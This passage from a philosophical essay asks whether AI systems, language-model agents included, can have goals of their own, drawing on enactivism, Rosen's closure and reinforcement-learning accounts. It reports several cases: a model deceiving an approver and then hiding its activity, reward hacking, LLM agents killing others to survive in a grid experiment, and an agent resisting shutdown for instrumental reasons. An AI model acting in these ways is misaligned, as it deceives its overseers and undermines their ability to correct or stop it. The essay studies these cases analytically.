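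Barandiaran and Rama also explain why a goal can't be whatever state a system ends up in. If it were, no system could fail to reach its goal, and the main goal of every organism would be to die. They think of a goal as a temporary bias in what the agent tends to do, which disappears once the agent has met the goal. This lets their account cover the proof, which would otherwise be a problem because people repeat habits but finish a proof once. The mathematician tries induction, then contradiction, and her success helps to sustain a life spent doing mathematics.

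The hunger strike is a harder case for Barandiaran and Rama. They in effect keep the content reading and replace the body with a network of habits, but starving to death destroys the habits as well. They could reply that fasting preserved the prisoners' way of life for some weeks, whereas giving in would have ended it immediately, but the prisoners weren't fasting to gain those weeks. People also set out to end their own way of life when they enter a monastery or leave a cult. Replacing one bad habit may strengthen the rest of the network, but a convert can want to get rid of nearly all of it. So this version still excludes some human goals, though fewer than a version based on metabolism.

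### The dilemma

If every intrinsic goal has to serve metabolism, then finishing a proof is not the mathematician's own goal, the prisoners' demands were not their own goals, and neither is much else that people care about. Nobody would accept such a strict test for human beings, so it would be unfair to apply it only to machines.

If a self-sustaining pattern of behaviour is enough for genuine goals, goals that do not serve survival have a source other than metabolism. A machine's lack of metabolism would then not show that it had no goals of its own. An argument that language models, for example, have no goals of their own would need to show that they lack the right patterns of behaviour or something else that goals require. Some enactive writers were comfortable with this conclusion early on. Barandiaran's slides quote Di Paolo's view that there may be ways to build artificial autonomy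 without "a fully autopoietic artificial system".

The bearer reading requires only that whatever has a goal maintains itself. The octopus, the bee, the prisoners and the mathematician were all metabolizing when they acted, so none of them is a counterexample. But metabolism doesn't determine what the mathematician is trying to prove or whether the proof is correct. The bearer reading therefore needs a further reason why only something that metabolizes could be trying to prove it.

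One possible reason is that habits still depend on a living body. Barandiaran and Rama say that the organization of behaviour rests on the biological organization and contributes to it. Di Paolo and Thompson go further and hold that nothing can have meaning for a system without a body. In animals, habits certainly depend on nerves and muscles, which the body has to keep repairing, and they end when the body dies.

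But depending on something is different from getting one's goals from it. The walker's habit also depends on the street and on gravity, and neither gives the walker a goal. A defender can reply that metabolism is special because the dependence runs both ways: the body supports the habit of eating breakfast, and breakfast supports the body. This is a better argument, but it leads back to the dilemma. If habits get their standards of success from this larger circle of body and behaviour, then a habit succeeds only by helping to keep the circle going, and the proof again counts as a success only if it does this. If habits set their own standards, then the mathematician needs her body to have goals, but it isn't what makes those goals hers.

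In a thought experiment from Barandiaran's slides, someone cuts the nerves that connect the system controlling a mammal's movements with the system regulating its organs. Students had to decide whether the animal's behaviour would then mean any less to it. A cat might well stop being hungry if its brain no longer received signals from its stomach, but it is hard to believe that it would stop wanting to catch a mouse. People with severe spinal injuries lose much of this signalling between brain and body, and they still have plans and ambitions. These cases make it less plausible that every goal gets its point from the regulation of the body, though they don't show that a goal can exist without a living body, since the body is alive in all of them.

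The most defensible version of the answer appeals to precariousness instead. A habit in a living brain fades without exercise, whereas the nodes in the simulation fade because Egbert and Barandiaran put a −1 in an equation. If Di Paolo and Thompson are right that a program can't fully reproduce this sort of decay, that counts against simulated habits, and perhaps against software in general. But their argument concerns material decay, not metabolism, and they allow that a body need not consist only of biochemical processes and that an autonomous system can include artificial parts, such as a neural prosthesis.

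## The argument that AI systems have no goals of their own

The self-maintenance condition has also been used in arguments about machines, beginning with robots. By the 2000s many researchers had turned from programs that only manipulated symbols to robots that moved about and sensed the results. Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke argued in 2009 that having a body and sensing the results of its movements weren't enough to give a robot purposes of its own, because its designer still decided what counted as doing well. Drawing on Jonas, Varela and Di Paolo, they called for machines that would generate their own identity and regulate their behaviour to preserve it.

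In 2022 Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman applied similar ideas to AI as a whole. They argued that an organism can find new uses for things, including uses nobody could have listed beforehand, whereas an algorithm is limited to possibilities that its programmers and data have already fixed. Jaeger's *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) extended the argument to large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

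Jaeger starts from the fact that a cell makes itself. The enzymes that read its genes are themselves made by reading genes, and they fold properly only because the cell regulates its own chemistry. The cell's first goal is to stay alive, which nobody gave it. Engineers, by contrast, keep a computer's software separate from its hardware so that one machine can run any program. A program always acts on behalf of some person or organization that supplied its instructions, its data and the computer it runs on. Jaeger concludes that even the most capable language model can't set its own goals and never will.

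Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches much the same conclusion from autopoiesis and natural selection. He calls AI systems "allotelic", meaning that their goals come from others. A model can work out subgoals, but only to serve a goal that a user gave it. It has picked up preferences from human writing and human feedback, but it has no values rooted in maintaining itself. If the power failed, he says, the model would stop, and the data centre's staff and equipment would have to restore the supply.

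### Three conditions applied to a language model

The most detailed version comes from Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, who explain how a language model works and then apply to it the three conditions on agency from *Defining Agency*. A model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. In symbols,

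x_(t+1) is drawn from P_θ( · | x_1, …, x_t),

where θ stands for the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output. Training fixes the weights beforehand. Given "Elephants don't play", an untrained model might rate "purple" as the likeliest next word. An algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the word that actually came next, "chess", and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds of this, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely.

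Barandiaran and Almendros find that the model fails the condition of individuality because it doesn't produce or sustain itself; people and machines outside it do. It fails the condition of normativity because others chose the error measure used to train it, and because nothing it does puts it at risk. They add that a model doesn't detect its own mistakes unless someone prompts it to check for them.

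Their verdict is more qualified on interactional asymmetry, which requires an agent to be the source of what it does. A prompt starts the model, which then "rolls down" a fixed though probabilistic path to the next output. But each output becomes part of the next input, so the model can partly escape this path by "rewriting the landscape" it rolls through. The effect is greater when engineers add memory, planning and tools, such as a web browser.

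This image goes well with the marble in the bowl, which never changes the shape of the bowl. Suppose that someone asks an AI agent, meaning a language model with tools and a program that keeps calling it, to fetch a report from a website. It requests the page and gets an error. If c_t is the text so far, a_t the model's output and o_t whatever comes back from the website, then

a_t is drawn from P_θ( · | c_t), and c_(t+1) = c_t + a_t + o_t,

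where the plus signs mean joining the texts end to end. The weights θ are the same at every step. But once the error message is in the text, the likeliest next output is no longer another request for the same page. It may be a search for a copy somewhere else. The rule for rolling hasn't changed, but the slope now leads in another direction.

Barandiaran and Almendros think this brings the system closer to agency but doesn't make it an agent, because it still has no identity or norms of its own. They compare the bare model with Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and runs his life from notes and photographs. The comparison is awkward for them because Leonard plainly has a goal, and it is still his even though he keeps it on paper. They can answer that Leonard is alive and has an identity to preserve, but then their objection to the model no longer rests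 on its missing memory.

They also don't think metabolism is required, since they accept that a self-sustaining network of habits can give a system an identity and norms. Their better reason for excluding language models is that a model's activity doesn't even affect the model. Each walk to work strengthens the walker's habit of going that way, but answering a million questions leaves a model's weights unchanged.

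### The argument in steps

Put together, and with one addition, the argument runs as follows:

1. Only systems that maintain themselves have goals of their own.
2. AI systems do not maintain themselves.
3. So AI systems have no goals of their own.
4. Whatever has no goals of its own is a reflex.
5. So AI systems are reflexes.

Jaeger, Heylighen, and Barandiaran and Almendros all defend some form of the first three steps. None of them states the fourth, though talk of a model's "fundamentally reactive nature" makes it easy to skip from the third step to the fifth.

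The fourth step doesn't follow from the theory that supports the others, because that theory allows for extrinsic goals like those of Jonas's torpedo. Jaeger grants that algorithms have purposes and even some ability to choose among tasks. Heylighen's allotelic system works out subgoals for itself. Barandiaran and Almendros say that machines carry out "operations", which one can interpret as means to an end state, while agents perform actions. All three descriptions allow for a machine that varies its means to reach an end, which a reflex doesn't do.

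As the knee jerk and the torpedo show, plasticity and self-maintenance vary independently, and AI systems fit into the same scheme:

| | The system maintains itself | The system does not maintain itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Its behaviour is plastic** | A bacterium swimming towards sugar | A homing torpedo; an AI agent that looks for another source when a page is missing |
| **Its behaviour is not plastic** | A person's knee jerk | A doorbell; a program that labels photographs |

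A system can fail the self-maintenance condition without being a reflex. The condition concerns whether the system maintains itself, while a reflex is a fixed response. A homing torpedo does not maintain itself, but it adjusts its course to follow its target. AI systems that do not maintain themselves can likewise behave in fixed or flexible ways. A program that labels photographs gives a fixed response to each picture, so it is fair to call it a reflex. Whether the same is true of an AI agent depends on what the agent does when something blocks its usual route.

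As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and few tasks of that length go as planned. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a more troubling case, which the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed. During a security test, an unreleased Anthropic model pursued its assigned goal by trying to deceive a person whose approval it needed. When someone challenged it, the model tried to make its earlier activity look harmless, and a leg that someone holds down does nothing comparable.

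Each output comes from a fixed rule applied to the text so far, so a sceptic might reply that the variation is only superficial. But Maturana thought that every living thing also follows fixed rules. Plasticity is a property of the whole process of meeting an obstacle and getting round it, even if the rule for each step is fixed.

A model that keeps finding ways around obstacles is persistent in Nagel's sense, even if it is imitating persistence and varies its means only because it learned from texts in which people do so. That possibility would matter to an account of where the ability came from.

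Organisms and machines still differ greatly in plasticity, the ability to vary the means to a goal. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) use a definition of intelligence they attribute to William James, a fixed goal with variable means, for both organisms and machines. In one of their examples, experimenters moved a tadpole's eyes to its tail. The eyes connected to the spinal cord and not directly to the brain, yet the tadpole could still learn from what it saw. Few machines would keep working after such a rearrangement. This is a reason to rank organisms higher in plasticity, but it doesn't show that everything ranked lower acts only by reflex.

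### Claims that have dated

Some of the evidence in these papers is about how AI systems are built and run, and some is about what they couldn't yet do. The two kinds of evidence have held up very differently over time.

Barandiaran and Almendros reported that agents scored far behind humans on tests of practical tasks and were poor at complex plans. They worried that errors would pile up with nobody there to correct them, so that a system following a recipe with 98 per cent accuracy might still put a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. The worry is reasonable if nothing catches the errors. If each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time and one failure ruins the whole, the chance of getting through 100 steps is

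0.98^100 ≈ 0.13.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to an agent that notices and repairs its bad steps, and without such repairs, agents could hardly finish day-long tasks. Barandiaran and Almendros leave the question of performance open, and most of their case doesn't depend on it. The exception is their remark that a model never realizes its mistakes unprompted, which they offer as a sign that it has no norms. But they also mention that developers now build self-checking into "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The remark therefore no longer holds for those models, although one can still say that the standard they check themselves against came from their training.

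Jaeger's predictions have fared worse. He listed seven marks of general intelligence, including common sense and the ability to handle ambiguous, ill-defined situations. He claimed that algorithms could manage only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning, and wrote that a purely formal system could contain no double meanings. But Barandiaran and Almendros, who agree with him about agency, report that language models can explain jokes, including funny pictures.

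In a 2026 paper, Heylighen argues that a model trained on what people write will choose intermediate steps that most people would find acceptable, because unacceptable ones are improbable. He allows for exceptions but expects safeguards to prevent them. The deception that Fourie describes is one of those exceptions, and it makes the general rule look too optimistic.

The claims about construction hold up better. A company's engineers and equipment keep a model in existence, its weights normally stay fixed while people use it, and the same computer would run any other program equally well. No improvement in performance changes these facts. But they support only the second step of the argument, that AI systems don't maintain themselves. They don't show whether a system has to maintain itself to have goals.

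### Goals that come from learning

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives an account of goals that does not involve self-maintenance. He begins with the philosopher Fred Dretske, who thought that action requires learning. For example, a bird that finds red pellets tasty learns to peck when its visual system enters a certain state, because that state correlates with red pellets. On Dretske's view, the bird's pecking is then an action.

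Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too permissive. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training linked that pattern to the label "panda" because of the correlation. So AlexNet meets the conditions, yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Butlin's explanation is that AlexNet's answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture it sees next, so it can't learn to do one thing for the sake of another.

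A program trained by reinforcement learning can. It receives a numerical reward after each output, and its outputs affect the situations it meets later. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, the program moves this estimate towards a better one, in proportion to the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

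Here R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for a little less.

Suppose a program plays a game in which it can take a coin, which is worth 1 point and ends the round, or pick up a key, which is worth nothing but opens a door worth 10 points. All estimates start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the program corrects each estimate by half the error. In the first round, it happens to take the key and open the door. The estimate for the key stays at 0 because the estimate for the door is still 0 when the program picks up the key. The estimate for the door then rises to 5. When the program takes the key again in the second round, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for the key rises to 2.25. The estimate for the coin can never exceed 1, so after two rounds the program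 prefers the key to the coin because the key leads to the door.

Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value and holds that a system is an agent, with goals, if and only if such a learning process shaped its outputs. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) adds that programs that use a model of their surroundings to look ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons.

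On Butlin's account, whether a system is an agent depends on its history. A program that has stopped learning is still an agent, because its past learning explains what it does now. But if an engineer trains a second program to copy the first by showing it the right move for each position, the copy isn't an agent, even if it behaves identically. The copy would be just as good at finding its way round obstacles, so Butlin's test and the test for plasticity can give different results. Butlin also accepts that an exact double of a human being, formed by chance in a swamp, wouldn't be an agent at first. Anyone who thought the heart of Bickhard's chance lion had a real function will find this hard to accept.

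By this standard, a language model that has only learned to predict text is not an agent, because during that training its predictions don't affect what text comes next. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides from Sorbonne Université, reports that Butlin later counted chatbots as agents if they had been further trained by reinforcement on human ratings, with the reservation that this training rewards single replies and not whole conversations. Butlin also counted the simulated inhabitants of a small virtual town, each of them a language model with a memory and a written list of goals. The clearest case was a system called Reflexion, which evaluates its own attempts and uses what it learns in the next one.

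A system can have a goal in this sense without wanting anything. Butlin borrows an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, of a man who turns on every radio he can but sees no point in doing so. Something in him drives the behaviour, yet it is odd to say that he desires to turn the radios on. Butlin thinks that desires also have to figure in practical reasoning and come from processes that tend to make them fit together, whereas the townspeople's goals were written down by designers. Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that an agent needs some unity of purpose. It has to weigh its goals against one another consistently enough that one action doesn't undo what the last was meant to achieve. A machine may well fail these demanding conditions, but they concern how its goals relate to one another, not what keeps it in existence.

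### Who chose the objective?

Defenders of the self-maintenance condition can reply to Butlin that somebody else chose the reward. The game-playing program heads for the door because a programmer decided to give points for reaching it. Barandiaran and Almendros raise this objection about the training of language models, and Jaeger raises it about algorithms in general.

But a bacterium never considered whether to stay alive, so it didn't choose its goals either, even though Jaeger says that organisms "set" their own. Heylighen traces its preferences to natural selection. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, taste stands in for selection by ruling out a meal that might have killed it. Heylighen says that reinforcement learning works in the same way, strengthening some responses and weakening others before anything worse happens. Both the animal and the learning program got their preferences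 from a process they didn't control.

He thinks the difference is that one process favoured survival in organisms and the other favoured usefulness to people in AI. That difference is real, but it is historical. Theorists from Bickhard to Mossio wanted goals and functions to depend on how a system works now, whatever its ancestors did. If a history of selection for survival makes values inherent, the chance lion has no inherent values, although it maintains itself. If self-maintenance is enough without that history, it doesn't matter what AI was selected for.

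The reply also treats the training objective as the goal of the trained system. During training, an algorithm calculates the error and adjusts the weights, but nothing needs to calculate that error when someone later uses the model. The outcomes the system then tends to bring about depend on its weights and the text it is given, and they can differ from the objective. Similarly, an animal that eats sweet fruit isn't trying to leave descendants, even if its taste for sweetness evolved because it helped its ancestors reproduce.

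It can also differ from what anybody wanted. Heylighen mentions reward hacking, in which a program finds a loophole that earns reward without doing what its designers intended. Suppose a bug gives the program in the example points for walking into a particular wall, and the program learns to reach that wall from wherever it starts. This isn't an extrinsic goal, because nobody wants the program to walk into the wall. If the goal isn't the program's own either, it seems to be nobody's.

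A defender could accept that conclusion and say that the program merely has a tendency, as the marble does, though a much more flexible one. The defender could add, correctly, that nothing is at stake for the program, since it would be no worse off if it never reached the wall again. But Butlin and the philosophers who follow Jonas disagree about whether a goal requires a stake, so the lack of one doesn't settle the matter. Pointing out who chose the reward doesn't settle it either, because that explains how the program came to behave as it does but leaves open what it is now doing.

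### Which system is on trial?

It isn't clear which system is meant by the claim that AI systems don't maintain themselves. Barandiaran and Almendros note this difficulty. The system could be the text passing through a language model, the operations that transform it, or the hardware underneath. Butlin and his co-authors call this "the individuation problem" in an abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work. They ask which entity, if any, we should identify as a mind, and their leading candidates include a single running conversation and a persona, the character that a model takes on.

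The claim is easiest to defend for the weights. They are a file of numbers that lasts as long as someone stores it, and like the marble at the bottom of the bowl, they don't have to do anything to persist. But a file doesn't fetch reports or look for another route when a page is missing, so it seems to be the wrong kind of thing to have goals, somewhat as a genome is the wrong kind of thing to be hungry. Butlin accordingly restricts his claims to running systems and excludes bare algorithms.

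A running instance is a better candidate for having goals of its own, since it does things and lasts only while the computer keeps working. Heylighen objects that nothing happens between one input and the next, so there is no continuing process to disturb. Enactive writers have also argued that a program isn't precarious, because someone can always stop it, restore it and get the same run again.

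Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues, including Froese, question that last point in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add can change the result. If a machine keeps three significant figures, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because it rounds each sum back down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Large models split their calculations among many processors, which don't always finish in the same order, and the network can amplify a tiny difference into a different sentence. Karelin and colleagues conclude that a run nobody can repeat is to some degree "mortal".

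This weakens the objection about exact repetition, but it doesn't make the run precarious. A long series of coin tosses is also practically unrepeatable, and nothing in it helps keep the series going. Someone can also save the text of a conversation and resume it a year later. The continuation may be different each time, but the conversation doesn't deteriorate in the meantime, as a starved cell does.

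The structural case against AI goals is less clear-cut for systems with memory and tools. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model in use keeps no trace of what it has processed, apart from the text fed back into it. But an agent that writes notes and consults them next week does keep a trace, and its activity affects what it does later, even though its weights stay the same. Under their own theory of habits, the question is then whether the notes and the behaviour they prompt sustain each other, which can't be determined from the weights alone. The agent's dependence on computers and electricity supplied by people doesn't settle the question either, since a walker's habits also depend on streets that other people maintain. The evidence of plasticity comes mainly from agents of this kind, so a conclusion about the weights doesn't apply to them without further argument.

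One can also count the company as part of the system. Its engineers repair the computers and store the weights, customers pay for what the model produces, and that money pays the engineers and the electricity bill. The model's output therefore helps to keep the model in existence. In *Autopoiesis Without Life?*, De Stefano (2025) makes the related point that machine learning isn't autopoietic, because it produces things for others to use, but that generative models have "quasi-autopoietic effects" on human communication once they take part in it.

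Even so, the company may not count as a self-maintaining system in the strict sense. By Montévil and Mossio's definitions, it would presumably split up into its employees' bodies, as their example of a group of hunters and cooks does, and the model would be something the employees look after. A looser definition might include the company. The model would then have a function in a larger system that has the goals, as a heart does in a body.

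That would fit a model that does what the company wants, but it fits much less well when a model deceives someone in a way that nobody at the company asked for or would have approved. Fourie notes that after OpenAI and Anthropic reported other incidents of unauthorized behaviour, nobody attributed the systems' actions to the company as a whole or to the developers who set up the tests.

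## Whether a machine could meet the condition

The argument that AI systems have no goals of their own relies on the premise that they don't maintain themselves. That is true of the AI systems engineers have built so far, but someone might build one that maintains itself. Rosen's argument in *Life Itself* seems to rule this out for anything that runs on a computer. He claimed that no Turing machine can simulate a system that is closed to efficient causation, as a cell is if it makes all its own catalysts. A Turing machine is an idealized model of calculation that Alan Turing described in 1936. It moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols and changing its internal state according to fixed rules. With enough tape, it can calculate anything that an ordinary computer can.

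### Programs that write one another

Rosen assumed that a simulation must use two separate states to represent a part that plays two roles. In a closed system every part plays two roles, because something in the system makes it and it helps to make something else. Once the simulation separates these roles, each maker needs another maker, and the regress that closure was supposed to stop returns. Rosen also required a simulation to halt after a finite number of steps with the answer on its tape, and a simulation caught in an endless regress never halts.

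Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, answered with a counterexample. They used the lambda calculus, a formal language from the 1930s in which any expression can serve as a function, as the input to a function or as its output. In Rosen's later version of his system, the product of metabolism, B, also does the job of the mapping β. If (fA) means "f applied to A", the system has three equations:

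- (fA) = B, for metabolism
- (ΦB) = f, for the repair of f
- (Bf) = Φ, for the replacement of Φ

Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives

f = ((fA)f)(fA).

This equation can have a solution even though it defines f in terms of itself. The equation x = x/2 + 1 also defines x in terms of itself, and its solution is 2, which is called a fixed point because halving it and adding 1 gives 2 again. The lambda calculus contains an expression Y that produces a fixed point for any expression G, so that YG = G(YG). If G is the rule that turns any x into ((xA)x)(xA), then f = YG solves the equation, and B and Φ follow from f. A programmer could therefore write three programs, each of which writes the next. Mossio and colleagues present this only as proof that a solution exists. No part of it resembles an enzyme, and they leave it to biologists who can program to find a version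 that does.

Rubin and colleagues object that the solution works only because it allows computations that never stop. If every computation has to finish, they argue, the model runs into the halting problem, Turing's result that no general procedure can determine whether any given program will stop. They think Rosen was right if "computable" means computable by a program that halts. They also doubt that the three equations represent his scheme accurately, and call their conclusions provisional.

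It is odd to require a simulated organism to halt. A program that controls traffic lights is meant to keep running, and an organism dies if its metabolism stops. Rubin and colleagues themselves describe biological closure as a process that never halts. The halting problem also concerns a procedure that would have to work for every program, so it doesn't prevent anyone from understanding or running a particular one. Mossio and colleagues had anticipated the objection, noting that the theory of computation has to include programs that never stop, because a machine that can run any program must be able to run those too.

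There is still dispute about whether the need to generate its own catalysts makes an organism impossible to simulate, but the need itself is not controversial, as Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010) note in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*. Gatherer and Galpin (2013), in *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra*, have since written out Rosen's system in another formal language. Enactive writers have a further reason not to rely on Rosen's proof. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, argues that it treats living systems as unchanging over time and independent of their material, and that no enactive writer can accept either assumption.

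### Simulating closure and having it

Mossio and colleagues didn't think they had shown how to make a computer self-producing. In a Turing machine the head is the only efficient cause, and nobody has built a machine whose operation makes its own head. A programmer who simulates an enzyme replaces something that acts with data for a processor to act on. A simulation could track every molecule in the three reactions that keep a vessel supplied with the catalysts STU and SU, but a processor made in a factory would do the work of both catalysts.

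Whether a program can imitate closure is a separate question from whether a machine can have it. Even if Rosen was wrong and a program can imitate closure, the computer running it still makes none of its own parts. If he was right, a program can't capture everything about an organism, but a machine is a physical object, and its organization need not come from a program. Somebody might one day assemble a working cell from bottled chemicals, and it would make its catalysts whether or not a computer could predict its behavior. *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, 2026) draws a similar distinction. An engineer can describe a Watt governor with an algorithm, but the governor controls the engine through the swing of its arms and calculates nothing.

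To find out whether a machine maintains itself, then, we have to look at the machine. Three questions cover most of what the theories since Jonas ask for:

1. Does the system act to preserve itself?
2. Would it run down if it did not?
3. Does it produce its own constraints, the structures that channel its processes?

The answer to all three questions is yes for a bacterium, but usually mixed for machines that people have built or imagined.

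### A Turing machine that looks for fuel

Enactive writers call a system autonomous if it is operationally closed, determines its own behaviour and is precarious. In *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017) argue that a physical Turing machine can be closed and self-determining, and that a precarious one is at least conceivable.

One argument starts with a thermostat whose sensor is in one house and whose radiator is in another. This circuit is open, because signals pass from the sensor to the radiator and nothing comes back. If both are in the same house, the radiator warms the sensor and the circuit closes through the air. An ordinary Turing machine's circuit closes in the same way, through its tape. Turing modelled the head on a person with a pencil and the tape on that person's paper, so the tape is the machine's surroundings, and what the head writes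 there affects what it reads later. A machine that read one tape and wrote on another would be open.

Villalobos and Dewhurst argue that Turing machines are self-determined because a 0 on the tape doesn't dictate what happens next. Depending on how they are built, one machine will replace the 0 with a 1 and move up, while another will leave it alone and move down. This is correct, but as Villalobos and Dewhurst acknowledge, Maturana thought it was true of every physical system, so it doesn't make Turing machines any more like organisms.

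Villalobos and Dewhurst imagine a mobile Turing machine that runs on chemical fuel and computes where to find more, so its computing and its fuel supply depend on each other. They say it would have some degree of precariousness, "or something close to that", but leave aside whether it would have norms or purposes.

Di Paolo and Thompson's definitions supply an enactive reply. The loop between head and tape doesn't obviously pass their test for closure, in which stopping one process must stop another, because the symbols stay where they are when the head stops. The fuel-seeking machine does better, since its computing and refuelling would stop together. But its parts would survive an empty tank, as a robot's parts survive a flat battery, so only its activity would stop.

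In a blog post about the argument, Dewhurst describes a stronger version, in which a computing mechanism finds its own energy and also maintains its own physical structure. He says this mechanism would be precarious in the same sense as living systems. If it replaced its sensors, motor and head as they wore out, it would be hard to disagree. But most of the self-maintenance would then be manufacturing directed by the computation, so the example doesn't show that computing by itself could make a system precarious.

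### Machines that keep themselves within limits

People have been building machines that regulate their own internal states since the 1940s. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby finished his "homeostat" in 1948. It had four identical units, each with a magnet that could swing to either side, and the position of each magnet set the current that its unit sent to the others. If a magnet swung too far from the centre, a switch in its unit moved through 25 settings, whose values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers, until the magnet stayed near the centre. The four switches allowed 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When Ashby reversed a connection between two units, the magnets would swing out of range, the switches would start moving again, and the machine would usually settle with different settings.

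The homeostat is plastic in an unusual way, because it changes its own wiring to get back to the same end. But it preserves the position of its magnets, and a magnet at the edge of its range does the homeostat no harm. The machine would also stay intact with the power off. It selects among constraints that Ashby made and produces none of its own.

In 2000 Di Paolo applied Ashby's idea to simulated robots with two wheels and two light sensors. A network of artificial neurons controlled each robot, and a neuron's connections changed only when its activity became too high or too low. Di Paolo used artificial evolution to select robots that approached lights and kept their neurons' activity within range. He then swapped the left and right sensors, much as inverting goggles swap left and right in a person's view. The robots turned away from the lights at first, but many later approached them again,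 although no robot had experienced this swap during evolution.

The swap pushed the neurons out of range, which changed their connections until the robot was approaching lights again and the neurons were back within range. The robot thus recovered its behaviour by restoring an internal balance, which makes it closer to an organism than a torpedo is. But a neuron outside its range didn't threaten the robot's existence. Di Paolo's selection created the link between stable neurons and approaching lights, and he could have selected for avoiding lights instead.

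In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials full of sensors, which could register a tear or a puncture as a threat to the machine's working order. Engineers usually make robots as tough as they can, so most of what happens to a robot does not affect how it works. The soft robot would use the signals from its sensors to regulate itself, and Man and Damasio hoped that something like feeling might develop from this. Such a robot could act to preserve itself, and its body could really be damaged. Whether it produced its own constraints would depend on the material. A skin that closed its own cuts would partly do so, although theQskin would originally have come from a factory.

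Much of the work since then has put the vulnerability into software. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, reviews ways of giving an artificial agent internal variables, such as its energy supply or temperature, each with a preferred range. (Interoception is the sensing of one's own internal state.) In one version, the agent learns from the reward

r = r_task − λc,

where r_task is the reward for its task, c measures how far the internal variables are outside their ranges, and λ sets how much that matters.

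Suppose a delivery robot should keep its battery above 20 per cent, and c rises by 1 for every percentage point below that. A delivery worth 10 would leave the battery at 12 per cent, so c would be 8. If λ is 1, the robot gains 10 − 8 = 2 by going. If λ is 2, it gets 10 − 16 = −6, and a robot that has learned this will stay at its charger. Candia-Rivera suggests that such a term may prevent success at a task from making up for serious internal damage. In this formula, though, a large enough task reward can always outweigh a finite penalty, and the designer decides how much the robot protects its battery by choosing λ. Candia-Rivera also says that artificial systems have no existential concern of their own.

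### Language models without food

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes an experiment that placed agents, each controlled by a language model, on a 30-by-30 grid. Staying still used 1 unit of energy per step, moving used 2 and reproducing used 150, while landing on an energy source gave 50. An agent whose energy fell below zero "died", and the program removed it from the grid. Agents could also give energy to others nearby, or kill them and take theirs. The instructions listed these rules but did not tell the agents to survive.

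In the harshest trials, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. In another test, the instructions told the agents to collect a treasure within 20 steps and warned them that the path crossed poison, which would soon kill them if they stepped on it. The table shows how often the models attacked the other agent and how often they obeyed the instruction to collect the treasure.

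| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when told it was a game | Went for the treasure despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

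When the path to the treasure was safe, every model except GPT-4o-mini obeyed every time. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models absorbed survival habits from human writing, where such habits are common.

Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per model, so GPT-4o's 83 per cent would be five attacks. Five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. A single survival instinct should also have shown up in both tests, but Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour half the time and always walked into the poison when told to, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never killed anyone and usually refused the poison.

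The prompts may explain part of this. They showed each agent its age, its parent and its descendants, and asked for its "thoughts and feelings", which could lead a model to write a story about survival. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attacks from 83 to 17 per cent, although the energy rules stayed the same. The treasure test is also hard to interpret, because the warning didn't say whether an agent would live long enough to reach the treasure. An agent may have stayed out of the poison just because the trip seemed pointless.

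Some of these agents did act to preserve themselves, but only a rule of the program would have made them run down otherwise. That rule deleted an agent's place on the grid and left the model's weights untouched. The agents also produced none of the structures that made them work.

A system can also preserve itself as a means to a task. Masumori and Ikegami mention the theory of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals will tend to protect themselves because most goals are easier to reach if the agent keeps running. Suppose an AI agent has to deliver a report on Friday and finds out an administrator will switch it off on Thursday. It may try to prevent this, but if it does, it is preserving itself for the sake of the report. It would have no reason to resist if another program could deliver the report just as well, or once it had delivered the report itself.

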